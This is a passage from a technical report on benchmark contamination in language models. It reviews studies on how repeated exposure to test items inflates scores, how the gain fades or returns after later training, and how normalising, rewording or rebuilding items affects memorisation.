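| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The larger models in the table also had more training data, which works against memorisation. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the gain from four copies rose from 5 points for the smallest model to 20 for the largest. For the smallest model, the gain from 12 copies fell from 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data to nothing measurable at 15 times the optimal amount.

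*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in larger models. The researchers trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was also trained on test items, each randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Accuracy on items that were left out rose little or not at all, and on one benchmark it fell. The second part of the formula was therefore small in this experiment.

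*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) changed the training objective instead of the data, to reward confident predictions more strongly. Accuracy rose on seen items and stayed about the same on unseen items, and the effect was again larger in larger models.

### Why long answers are harder to recall

Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a small increase in the probability of the right option can change the result. In MATH, a set of competition problems, the model has to write out a solution. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH's test set of 5,000 problems and solutions. Their detailed analysis of how the effect scales covers 0 to 316 copies.

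Accuracy hardly changed with up to 10 copies in the training data, but it rose sharply at around 100 and approached 100% at the highest levels. The loss, which measures how improbable the reference solutions are under the model, fell with far fewer copies. In almost every case, a single copy lowered it below the researchers' estimate of the minimum achievable on clean data with unlimited computation. This relative advantage grew with model size. A model can therefore assign a much higher probability to a solution and still be unable to write it out.

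The reason is that the model has to stay on the memorised path at every token. If it does so with probability 0.99 each time, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, prediction gets easier as more of the solution is on the page. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as

ℓ(t) ≈ E + A·t^(−α)

where E is the part that never goes away and α is how fast the rest shrinks. The probability of reproducing T tokens is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, that probability falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the sum stops growing, and the model can recite a solution of any length. Models with few copies were in the first situation, and heavily contaminated ones were in the second.

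Random sampling makes recitation even harder. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

The answer to the chart item is a single year, so its length does not protect it from memorisation. Asking for a long written answer would help only if the grader checked all of it, because a model that recalls "2018" can write its own explanation for it.

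### Forgetting, and what later training brings back

Extra training data reduces the gain in these experiments largely because the model forgets the test questions. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions into one stretch of a small model's training, then continued with fresh text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, even questions that had been repeated 144 times gave no advantage. When the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Spreading the questions evenly through training left the largest gain, larger than concentrating them near the end.

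They also inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of this gain disappeared over the first 13% of the remaining training. On two of the benchmarks, about 2 points of the gain remained.

For models too expensive to retrain, Bordt and colleagues roughly estimated forgetting from weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. With learning rate γ and decay setting λ, the direct contribution of an old update shrinks by a factor of (1 − γλ) per step. If γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of it is left after 100,000 steps. The small models forgot faster than this calculation implies. On that basis, the researchers estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the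 first 40%. The estimate is plausible, but it does not cover items that recur throughout training, as copies of a popular benchmark would.

Benchmark builders also cannot count on a model forgetting items it saw near the end of training. In the Hubble experiments, the final model did not memorise texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised those seen only in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. With BERT, however, Magar and Schwartz got the largest gains from early exposure, perhaps because the learning rate fell during training, so later examples changed the model less.

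A gain that has faded may also return after further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models of up to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of GSM8K and MBPP inserted into the first 2 billion. By the end of the run, the contaminated models had no consistent advantage over clean ones. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on separate practice problems, they led by 2 to 4 points in nearly every comparison. GSM8K has only about 1,300 test problems, so any one gap has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, and the evidence comes from the gap recurring across models. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did better on related tests they had not seen, which suggests that some of the gain was real ability.

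Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning had the opposite effect on heavily contaminated models. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems lowered the loss on the test problems for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of them, but raised it for models that had seen more. The two experiments differ in amount of exposure, timing and measure, so they do not settle how post-training affects a contaminated frontier model, but they do show that a builder cannot assume early exposure is harmless.

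### Three kinds of recall

Whether changing an item reduces the gain depends on what the model recalls.

In verbatim recall, the model reproduces the item's own text. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave base models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other items from the same test, none of which were in the prompt. It reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval this way, together with their reference solutions, including a typing error in one of them.

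Changing a problem's wording or numbers can disrupt this kind of recall. Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the MATH problems and, in a separate version, changed their numbers. Their largest model scored at most 0.04% on either version, even after training on 3,162 copies of the originals. The drop was as large as it could be because the model had no mathematical ability. A capable model would still solve the changed problems that it could work out without recall.

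In answer recall, the model has learned to link some cue in the item to the correct answer, without necessarily being able to recite the item. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolated this effect with 2,048 newly written database and programming tasks. Each task had a unique key and four options, and only a private list showed which option went with which key, so a model could not work out the answer through skill. Singh split the tasks in half and trained two adapters (small sets of added parameters) for each model and type of task, one on the answers to each half. Every task was therefore tested with one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain any difference in scores.

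Without exposure, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 7.2 points for Mistral 7B and by 4.3 to 10.7 points for Gemma 4 31B. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gains (3.2 to 10.3 points), while renaming the fields or tables reduced them to between 2.8 and 5.6 points. The altered tasks still contained the key and the correct option, so the model could use the link between them.

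This is strong evidence that exposure can cause a higher score without verbatim recall. The size of the effect is less informative, because the adapters were trained on each answer 64 times, in two formats, and Singh ran them at reduced strength and with random sampling. An artificial key is also a cleaner cue than most real items contain.

To disrupt answer recall, a builder has to change the answer or remove the details that prompt it. A reworded chart question that still mentions unemployment, Coast and North may still prompt the model to recall 2018. If the builder draws a new chart in which the lines cross in 2016, a model that recalls 2018 will be wrong.

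The third kind is familiarity with the type of task. *Train Once, Answer All* found that training a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, another such set, by 6.2 points. Changing individual items does little to reduce familiarity, because the model is not relying on any particular item. Using less predictable sources and question types might reduce it, though some familiarity comes from legitimate practice.

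### Correcting scores with inserted items

Another approach is to leave the items alone and subtract the inflation afterwards. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add some test items to the training data a known number of times. These items show how a membership score such as Min-K% behaves when exposure is certain, so the developer can convert the scores of other items into probabilities of exposure. The best general method combines three numbers for each item i:

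- mᵢ, the estimated probability that the item was in the training data
- cᵢ, the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure, based partly on how another model does on the item
- yᵢ, which is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not

The corrected score is the average of mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ over all items. If the model gets an item right (yᵢ = 1), and mᵢ is 0.8 and cᵢ is 0.5, the item counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of a correct answer.

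The researchers tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models, using the clean model's score in each pair as the true score. They drew sets of 500 items, 30% of them exposed. The table shows the typical error on MMLU in percentage points.

| Exposed items | No correction | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
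| Easy items only, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard items only, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

By the inflation formula, an error of 13.1 points with 30% of items exposed means a gain of about 44 points on each exposed item. The correction works well in this case because heavily repeated items are easy to detect, as in the OLMo 2 experiment. Items with one copy are almost impossible to detect, but they add little to the score. The method does badly when exposure depends on difficulty, and it makes the score much worse when only easy items were exposed. This is a weakness because the builder seldom knows which items leaked.

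About ten inserted items were enough to calibrate the exposure estimate, though estimating cᵢ took several hundred. The method needs the developer's cooperation because only the developer can put a known number of copies into the training data. A builder who posts items online will not know how many copies remain after crawling and filtering. The developer must also identify the inserted items and provide log-probabilities. The tests used only exact copies, so it is unclear how well the correction would handle paraphrases or a source document that reveals the answer.

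### From small models to frontier models

The controlled experiments agree on the direction of most effects: more copies and larger models increase the gain, and more fresh data reduces it. The sizes of these effects do not carry over to frontier models. In the MATH experiment, 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of the largest model's training tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.001%, which would reduce the gain. Frontier models are also thousands of times larger, which would increase it, and no experiment has varied both factors at that scale. *Train Once, Answer All* describes an intermediate case, a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. Four copies of a question added about 1 point and 144 copies about 19, much less than in the table from Bordt and colleagues.

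Experiments that deliberately contaminate training data may also overstate the effect of natural contamination. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) used dated web text to check whether the model PIT-4B assigned higher probability to correct answers after benchmarks containing them had appeared online, and found no such increase. A partial search of the text found little overlap with the test items, and most of it came from source pages such as WikiHow rather than answer keys. The researchers sampled only a small part of each year's data and acknowledge that they cannot rule out leakage.

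Natural exposure can still be severe in recent releases. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated the scores of four base models on 20 benchmarks, counting every item a model had reproduced in full as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This adjustment assumes that a model would have failed every reproduced item without exposure, so ERNIE's 16.6-point loss is an upper limit on inflation from those items. Items it had memorised but did not reproduce in full could have inflated its score further.

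The evidence on models after post-training is less direct. The same researchers gave 63 command-line tasks to Kimi K3.1 Pro and used a model to judge whether Kimi mentioned requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. The judge found that it did so on 9 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. For instance, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked for its instructions in a task on four-part harmony, it listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests checked. But a musician might guess conventional ranges, and a stronger model may be better at guessing requirements in general, so some of these cases may not be recall.

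On 89 familiar coding tasks, changing the requirements or the starting code lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop may come from exposure, but the changed tasks may also be harder. To separate the two effects, a builder would need results from a model known not to have seen the original tasks.

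## Normalising wording and format

To reduce the benefit a model gets from exposure to benchmark items, builders can start by normalising them, which means rewriting every item into one house style for wording, notation, layout, names, option order, units and metadata such as file names. This takes little effort, and builders can do it with benchmarks that are already public. Experiments so far suggest that rewording can disrupt word-for-word recall but removes little of the gain from exposure on multiple-choice items.

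### One house style

With a house style, the builder decides once how to phrase each type of question and words every item that way. The rewritten items are easier to check than random paraphrases, which only have to differ from the originals, so one may be formal and the next casual. A house style also removes differences in format that would show where each item came from.

Normalisation also keeps the question and its answer the same, whereas changing the values in a figure produces a new answer. Builders often combine the two. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a benchmark whose builders paraphrased olympiad problems and renamed the points in geometry problems, but also changed numbers and added distracting information.

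For the chart item, normalisation could go as follows:

1. **Write the rules.** The builder sets a template for each type of question and a rule for units, option order, labels and file names.
2. **Apply the mechanical rules with a script.** The script sorts the options, renames the file and deletes its metadata.
3. **Rewrite the question.** A person or a language model fits it to the template.
4. **Solve it again.** Someone who has not seen the original answers the new version, and the builder compares the two answers.

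| Part of the item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question | In which year did unemployment on the Coast first fall below unemployment in the North? | What is the first year in which the unemployment rate (%) for Coast is lower than for North? |
| Options | (a) 2015, (b) 2017, (c) 2018, (d) 2020 | A. 2015, B. 2017, C. 2018, D. 2020 |
| Text around the chart | Figure number, report title, source line | None |
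| File name | labour-report-2023-fig-3-2.png | item-0417.png |
| File metadata | Author, date, name of the original PDF | None |

The new version drops the distinctive phrase "first fall below", the source's formatting and a file name that points to the report. A file name or other identifier can matter. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, produced details of a SWE-bench task from its identifier alone. The new version still has the same regions, years, line shapes and answer, 2018, so the main cues that could help a model recall the answer remain.

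The option rule changes nothing here because the years were already in ascending order, so the answer is still third. Renaming the regions would remove a stronger cue, but the builder would also have to change the chart labels. Renaming is easier in text-only items. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model proposes a new name for a variable and a program rejects any name already in the problem. Constants such as π keep their names.

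### Fidelity and resistance

A builder judging a rewrite needs to know whether it changed the test and whether exposure to the original items still helps a model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, proposed a measure for each. Let D be the original benchmark of n items and D′ the rewritten one. Let M be a model that has not seen D, and M⁺ the same model after training on D. R(M, D)ᵢ is 1 if M gets item i of D right and 0 otherwise.

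Fidelity = 1 − (1/n) Σ |R(M, D)ᵢ − R(M, D′)ᵢ|

Resistance = 1 − (1/n) Σ |R(M, D′)ᵢ − R(M⁺, D′)ᵢ|

Fidelity is the share of items on which the unexposed model gets the same result before and after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten items on which the exposed and unexposed models get the same result. The table gives invented results for ten items.

| Model | Version | Results on items 1 to 10 | Score |
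|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | Original | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 6 |
| Exposed | Original | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 9 |
| Unexposed | Rewritten | 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 4 |
| Exposed | Rewritten | 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 6 |

The rewrite changed the unexposed model's result on items 4, 5, 6 and 7, so fidelity is 0.6. After the rewrite, the two models' results differ on items 8 and 9, so resistance is 0.8. Without the rewrite, they differ on three items, so resistance is 0.7.

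The rewrite made the test two points harder, and exposure was still worth two points. A builder who looked only at scores might conclude that the rewrite had removed all the inflation, because the exposed model fell from 9 to 6, the unexposed model's score on the original test. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) raises the same objection to using the gap between average scores to judge methods that suppress memorisation during testing.

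Both measures need a point of comparison. If a model gets 70% right on each of two tests and its results on them are independent, the results will still match on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of paired items. A fidelity of 0.65 is therefore very low. Resistance can be high even if a model has memorised the whole test, because the model already gets nearly every item right and has little left to gain.

### Twenty strategies compared

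Sun and colleagues used these measures to test 20 published or newly combined ways of rewriting a benchmark. They began with 14 models and kept the ten that passed three contamination tests. These ten had between 3 billion and 34 billion parameters. The five benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K and RepliQA (questions about invented people and places). They used GPT-4o to rewrite the benchmarks.

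The researchers then contaminated every model with every benchmark in two ways. In the mild recipe, they repeated the benchmark three times, mixed it with 20,000 general instruction examples and trained for one pass. In the intensive recipe, they trained on the benchmark alone for three passes. Each item therefore appeared three times in training under both recipes.

Sixteen strategies kept the meaning of the question. Eleven of these made one kind of change, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding typing errors, translating the item or shuffling the options. The other five combined several changes. One combination, ITD, adds a relevant scenario, changes the sentence structure, substitutes synonyms and rewords the options. Another, MPA, makes the same changes, adds wrong options and shuffles all the options. The remaining four strategies replaced the questions with new ones based on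 them. The table shows average results on MMLU.

| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| New sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| Shuffled options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
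| New question on related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Small edits did not significantly improve resistance. ITD and MPA significantly improved it on some benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and RepliQA, but none of the 16 strategies that kept the meaning did so on all five benchmarks. Per 1,000 MMLU questions, intensive exposure changed 148 results on the original wording and 111 on MPA's version, a reduction of 37. But switching to MPA's version changed 314 of the unexposed models' results.

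Some of MPA's rewrites introduced errors. For example, one TruthfulQA item asks at what age you can vote, and MPA added a scenario set in the United States, which made the original answer incorrect.

The researchers tested only ARC-Challenge and MMLU with the four strategies that write new questions, and all four significantly improved resistance. Resistance reached about 0.97 for questions about related facts and questions that required analysis. But these strategies replaced the test with a different one. For example, an MMLU item asks which of two actions is clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards. The new version asks for the philosophical definition of "moral wrong", and a human expert judged the model's own answer incorrect.

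Rewording gave its most encouraging results on RepliQA. Translation into Chinese raised resistance under the mild recipe from 0.709 to 0.966, but had no such effect on MMLU. One likely reason is that RepliQA has no answer options, so a model has to produce the answer instead of recognising it. Fidelity was above 0.95 for every strategy, but this means little because the unexposed models could rarely answer these questions in any wording. One model gained 92.9 points from intensive exposure, so it must have scored 7.1% or lower beforehand.

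The study did not test a house style. The closest methods it tested were changing sentence structure, substituting synonyms, and Clean-Eval, which combines both with translation into Chinese and back. On MMLU, Clean-Eval had a fidelity of 0.881 and resistance of 0.886 and 0.861, barely better than no change. A house style that also removed file names and source formatting might do somewhat better, but nobody seems to have measured this.

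The results may not carry over to frontier models, which are much larger than any in the study. The researchers contaminated the models by fine-tuning them on exact copies of benchmark items. They checked that the original models were clean with tests that miss a lot of exposure, although RepliQA's invented content avoids that problem. They also did not give the unexposed models comparable fine-tuning on other data, so the fine-tuning itself may have changed some results. This might explain why resistance on GSM8K stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 however the researchers changed the questions.

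### What survives rewording

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, support the main finding with an experiment that has a better control. They fine-tuned models on general instructions mixed with leaked test items, each repeated three times. They trained the comparison models on the same number of examples, all general instructions. The table shows how many percentage points higher the exposed models scored on MMLU.

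| Model | Leaked items, original wording | Leaked items, paraphrased | Other MMLU items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.1 | 44.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.5 | 33.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 7.1 |

Paraphrasing the leaked items with ITD removed almost none of the gain, lowering the exposed models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. The models had apparently learned which option went with the meaning of the question. On TruthfulQA, Mistral gained 69 points on leaked items and 59 on items it had never seen, so most of that gain did not depend on recalling the particular item.

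These results agree with Singh's finding on answer recall. But rephrasing removed the gain in Schaeffer and colleagues' MATH experiment, where small models had to reproduce whole memorised solutions. Normalisation is therefore probably most useful for items with long written answers. The chart item, which has four options and a one-word answer, is close to the worst case for normalisation.

Translation does not reliably block recall either. Abbas and colleagues found that training models on Arabic versions of MMLU raised English scores. Their results on option order were mixed. After training on half the translated items, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave the position from before the shuffle in 64.5% of cases in a test with one option hidden, against 25% by chance. The other three models showed no consistent effect. On ordinary questions with shuffled options, all four models chose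 the old position at about the chance rate. Shuffling thus removes a cue that models may seldom use, and in Sun and colleagues' study it changed almost a fifth of unexposed models' results on MMLU.

### Deployed models on reworded questions

Researchers have also given reworded questions to deployed models, but nobody outside the companies knows which items those models have seen. The results combine the effects of a changed test and weaker recall, so researchers cannot use them to measure fidelity or resistance separately.

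In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the most common result across the wordings differed from the result on the original. For example, GPT-4o's score on MATH-500 stayed the same when each problem was scored by its most common result, although the result changed on 9.7% of the problems. Models often failed the original and solved a paraphrase, which memorisation of the original cannot explain. Faghih and colleagues therefore warn that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination.

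Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, do interpret such drops as signs of memorisation. They gave six models 100 MMLU questions, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when the questions were paraphrased. Four models lost between 6.0 and 13.6 points, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 improved. Several of these differences could be chance, because if a fifth of a model's results change between the two versions, the difference in its score has a margin of error of about 9 points. DeepSeek-R1's 29% on the original questions is also very low for that model, so the researchers may have had trouble extracting its answers.

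Rewording can also change a model's results on items it has presumably never seen. *PersistBench* (2026), a new benchmark on how models misuse stored memories, includes a check on 50 reworded samples. In one category, Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from 68% to 76%, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 36% to 34%. A change of 8 points on a small sample is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model saw the items in training.

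Memorisation is a more likely explanation when rewording consistently lowers performance. Experts wrote mathematically equivalent versions of the theorem-proving problems in *MathAdv* (2026), and most models solved only the original more often than they solved only the new version. But there were few such cases, and some new versions may have been harder.

In the largest of these comparisons, rewording lowered scores but had little effect on rankings. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, keeping the options in their original order. If some models had been much more exposed to the questions in training than others, and paraphrasing had removed their advantage, the rankings should have shifted. Stable rankings could mean that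 exposure was similar across models, that it added little to the scores, or that its benefit remained after paraphrasing.

### When the standard wording is the familiar one

Rewriting questions in a house style could help a model benefit more from having seen them in training. If a builder wrote the chart question in an unusual way and a student then posted it on a forum in plainer words, normalising the question might bring it closer to the forum post. Language models also write a great deal of synthetic training text in a tidy question-and-answer form that resembles a typical house style. If the builder publishes the rewritten benchmark, later models may learn its templates.

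The builder can download an open corpus, such as Olmo 3's, and search it for both wordings. A match would be a good reason to choose another template.

For a more direct check, the builder can write unpublished questions in the style of the old ones, normalise both groups and compare how much their scores change. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 82% to 75% on 500 old items and from 70% to 68% on 500 new ones. The old items lost 5 points more, which suggests that their original wording was helping the model. If the old items had gained relative to the new ones, the model would probably be more familiar with them in the house style than in their original wording.

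This check needs many items. If 15% of results change in each group, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 4.8 points. The new items must also match the old ones in type and difficulty. Even then, the comparison shows only inflation that depends on wording, so it would not detect memorisation if a model recalls 2018 equally well from either version of the chart question.

For an open-weight model, the builder can measure resistance directly by fine-tuning one copy on the original items and another on unrelated material, then testing both on the house-style versions. The result may not hold for a frontier model, but it would show whether a given set of rules has any effect.

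### Errors and habits of the rewriting model

Rewriting thousands of items by hand is slow, so most builders will use a language model, but the model can change an item's meaning. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with two automatic checks, and human reviewers agreed with the pipeline on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 items might contain 20 to 80 doubtful rewrites. When they also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrased GSM8K question, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's result changed fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore have caused some of the apparent sensitivity to wording.

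A template can also introduce errors. The house-style chart question has the same answer as the original only because unemployment started higher on the Coast than in the North. If it had started lower, the first year in which the Coast was lower would be 2012, the first year on the chart, even though the Coast's line had not yet fallen below the North's.

The choice of rules also matters because some changes in wording cause more errors than others. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 kinds of rewording on eight open-weight models. Adding whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, while breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. The most damaging changes were largely the same across models. A house style should therefore keep each item as a single plain question. However, the study did not control for contamination,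 so the edits that caused the fewest errors may also be the ones that leave recall of memorised answers intact.

The same study describes a way to check that a rewrite keeps the original answer. A second model is given only the new version and judges whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer. In the published example of a problem split into smaller questions, the excerpt includes a question about the thickness of four books but gives no measurements. If the full version also left them out, the tested model was right to reply that it lacked information, and the check had failed. People should therefore review a random sample of the rewrites, along with every item where rewriting changes the result of a model that was probably not trained on the original.

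The rewriting model may also score higher on questions in its own wording. In Reddy and Karmakar's test, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its score rose by 8.9 points while most other models' scores fell. With so few questions, that could be chance, but a builder can avoid the doubt by using a rewriting model that won't be tested.

A builder can also repeat the rewriting with another model and see whether the results hold. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports the same pattern of results with paraphrases by Claude, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5. Thakur and colleagues measured the share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one new wording. The average share was 36.2% when Mistral Large rewrote the problems and 34.5% when Qwen3-30B replaced it. If results agree across rewriting models, one model's style is unlikely to explain them. However,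 the rewriting models may share habits, and Thakur and colleagues had no human check that could reveal such habits.

It is safest to let scripts handle option order, units, labels and file names, and to use a language model only for the wording. The builder should run that model locally to keep unpublished items private.

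## Rebuilding figures, code and documents instead of copying them

Normalisation does not change the asset, so the chart item in house style still shows the same lines and has the same answer. Reconstruction means making a new asset instead of copying one. It can remove much more of the benefit of exposure, but it is also more likely to change how hard the test is.

### Three grades of reconstruction

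The builder of the chart item could replot the office's figures with different software, colours and proportions. The builder could also keep the three regions, twelve years and single crossing, but invent unemployment rates that make the lines cross in 2016. The most thorough option is to make a new chart that tests the same skill. It might show monthly passengers on two bus routes, with a question about when one route first carried fewer than the other.

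| What the model retains from training | Same data redrawn | Values altered | New chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | Helps a little, because the lines keep their shapes | Misleads | No help |
| The answer, 2018 | Helps | Misleads | No help |
| The source report or its spreadsheet | Helps | Misleads | No help |
| Practice on similar questions | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Redrawing a chart protects only against recall of the picture itself, but changing the values can also reveal whether models recall the old answer. Suppose the builder keeps the old answer, 2018, as a wrong option. A model that misreads the chart should tend to choose years close to the crossing, such as 2015 or 2017. If models choose the old answer far more often than other wrong options across hundreds of altered items, recall is the likely reason. The builder should rename the regions and label the data as invented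 to avoid publishing false statistics about real places.

A new chart has the fewest links to the original, but exposure to the original may still have some effect. In one strategy that Sun and colleagues tested, a model wrote questions in the style of the old ones but about different concepts. Intensive training on the original MMLU items changed models' results on 10.7% of these new questions, compared with 14.8% of the originals. Some of those changes may come from the fine-tuning itself.

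### Code, websites and text passages

Builders can apply the same grades to other assets.

| Asset | Same content rebuilt | Content altered | New asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository with a bug | New names and file layout, same bug | Different required behaviour, so the published fix fails | Another program that needs a similar repair |
| Shop website with a task to find the cheapest kettle | New page design, same catalogue | New prices, so another kettle is cheapest | A library website with a comparable search task |
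| Text passage with a question | Paraphrase | Changes to the facts that determine the answer | A passage about invented people and places |

Some recent benchmarks generate altered items from templates. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, describe two from 2025, FinChain for finance and EngTrace for engineering. One FinChain template is a question about how much cash a company paid in tax, given its tax expense for the year and the tax it owed at the start and end. If the expense is $30,000 and the amount owed rises from $6,000 to $9,000, the company paid $27,000. A program can change the company and the amounts and calculate the new answer with the same formula.

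*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba Group, is a loose parallel for websites and applications, since the tested model does the rebuilding. The model operates a running application and writes its own working copy, which is then checked with hidden tests based on the original. Across 250 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 58.1%, but its copies passed every programmatic test on only 2.8% of tasks. Models reproduced static layout more reliably than interactions and calculated results. A builder who has an agent rebuild a website should therefore test what the site does as well as how it looks. The builder could use the same method, recording what happens after certain actions on the original site, then repeating them on the new one and comparing the results.

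The comparisons below between original and rebuilt tests all use text questions, mostly school mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about rebuilt charts, repositories and websites.

### Altered values in GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on these 5,000 questions. For 21 models, accuracy on the original 100 questions was near the top of the range for the 50 altered sets. Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and also argued that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

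Another explanation is that the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) examines the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example. In the original question, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the solver has to find the number of balls, which is 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original question.

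The post estimates the effect of these ranges from models' accuracy on plain addition. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three arithmetic steps right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost between the original and altered questions. For Llama 3 8B, however, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation also covers only one template.

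Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the whole dataset and found that its numbers do tend to be larger than those in GSM8K. They measured the size of the numbers in a question as

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written as digits. For the toy question, γ is log₁₀(31) + log₁₀(8) + log₁₀(9) + log₁₀(62), or about 5.1. A version with 80 blocks, 40 animals, 60 rings and 300 toys has a γ of about 7.8.

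They then retested 20 of the open-weight models with a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty, which matters because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change between original and altered questions, and in half of those the change was no longer significant after controlling for γ. But a non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero, particularly with only 100 original questions. A model that gets 88 of 100 right could plausibly have an underlying accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 93%.

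The choice of values can greatly affect accuracy, even within a template's ranges. Mondorf and colleagues tested older open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, changing one slot at a time to search for the versions that were hardest for each model. The drop in accuracy from the original problems was up to five times as large on these versions as on randomly chosen ones. A builder who makes only one altered version of each item could therefore end up with an unusually hard or easy set, and should draw several versions at random.

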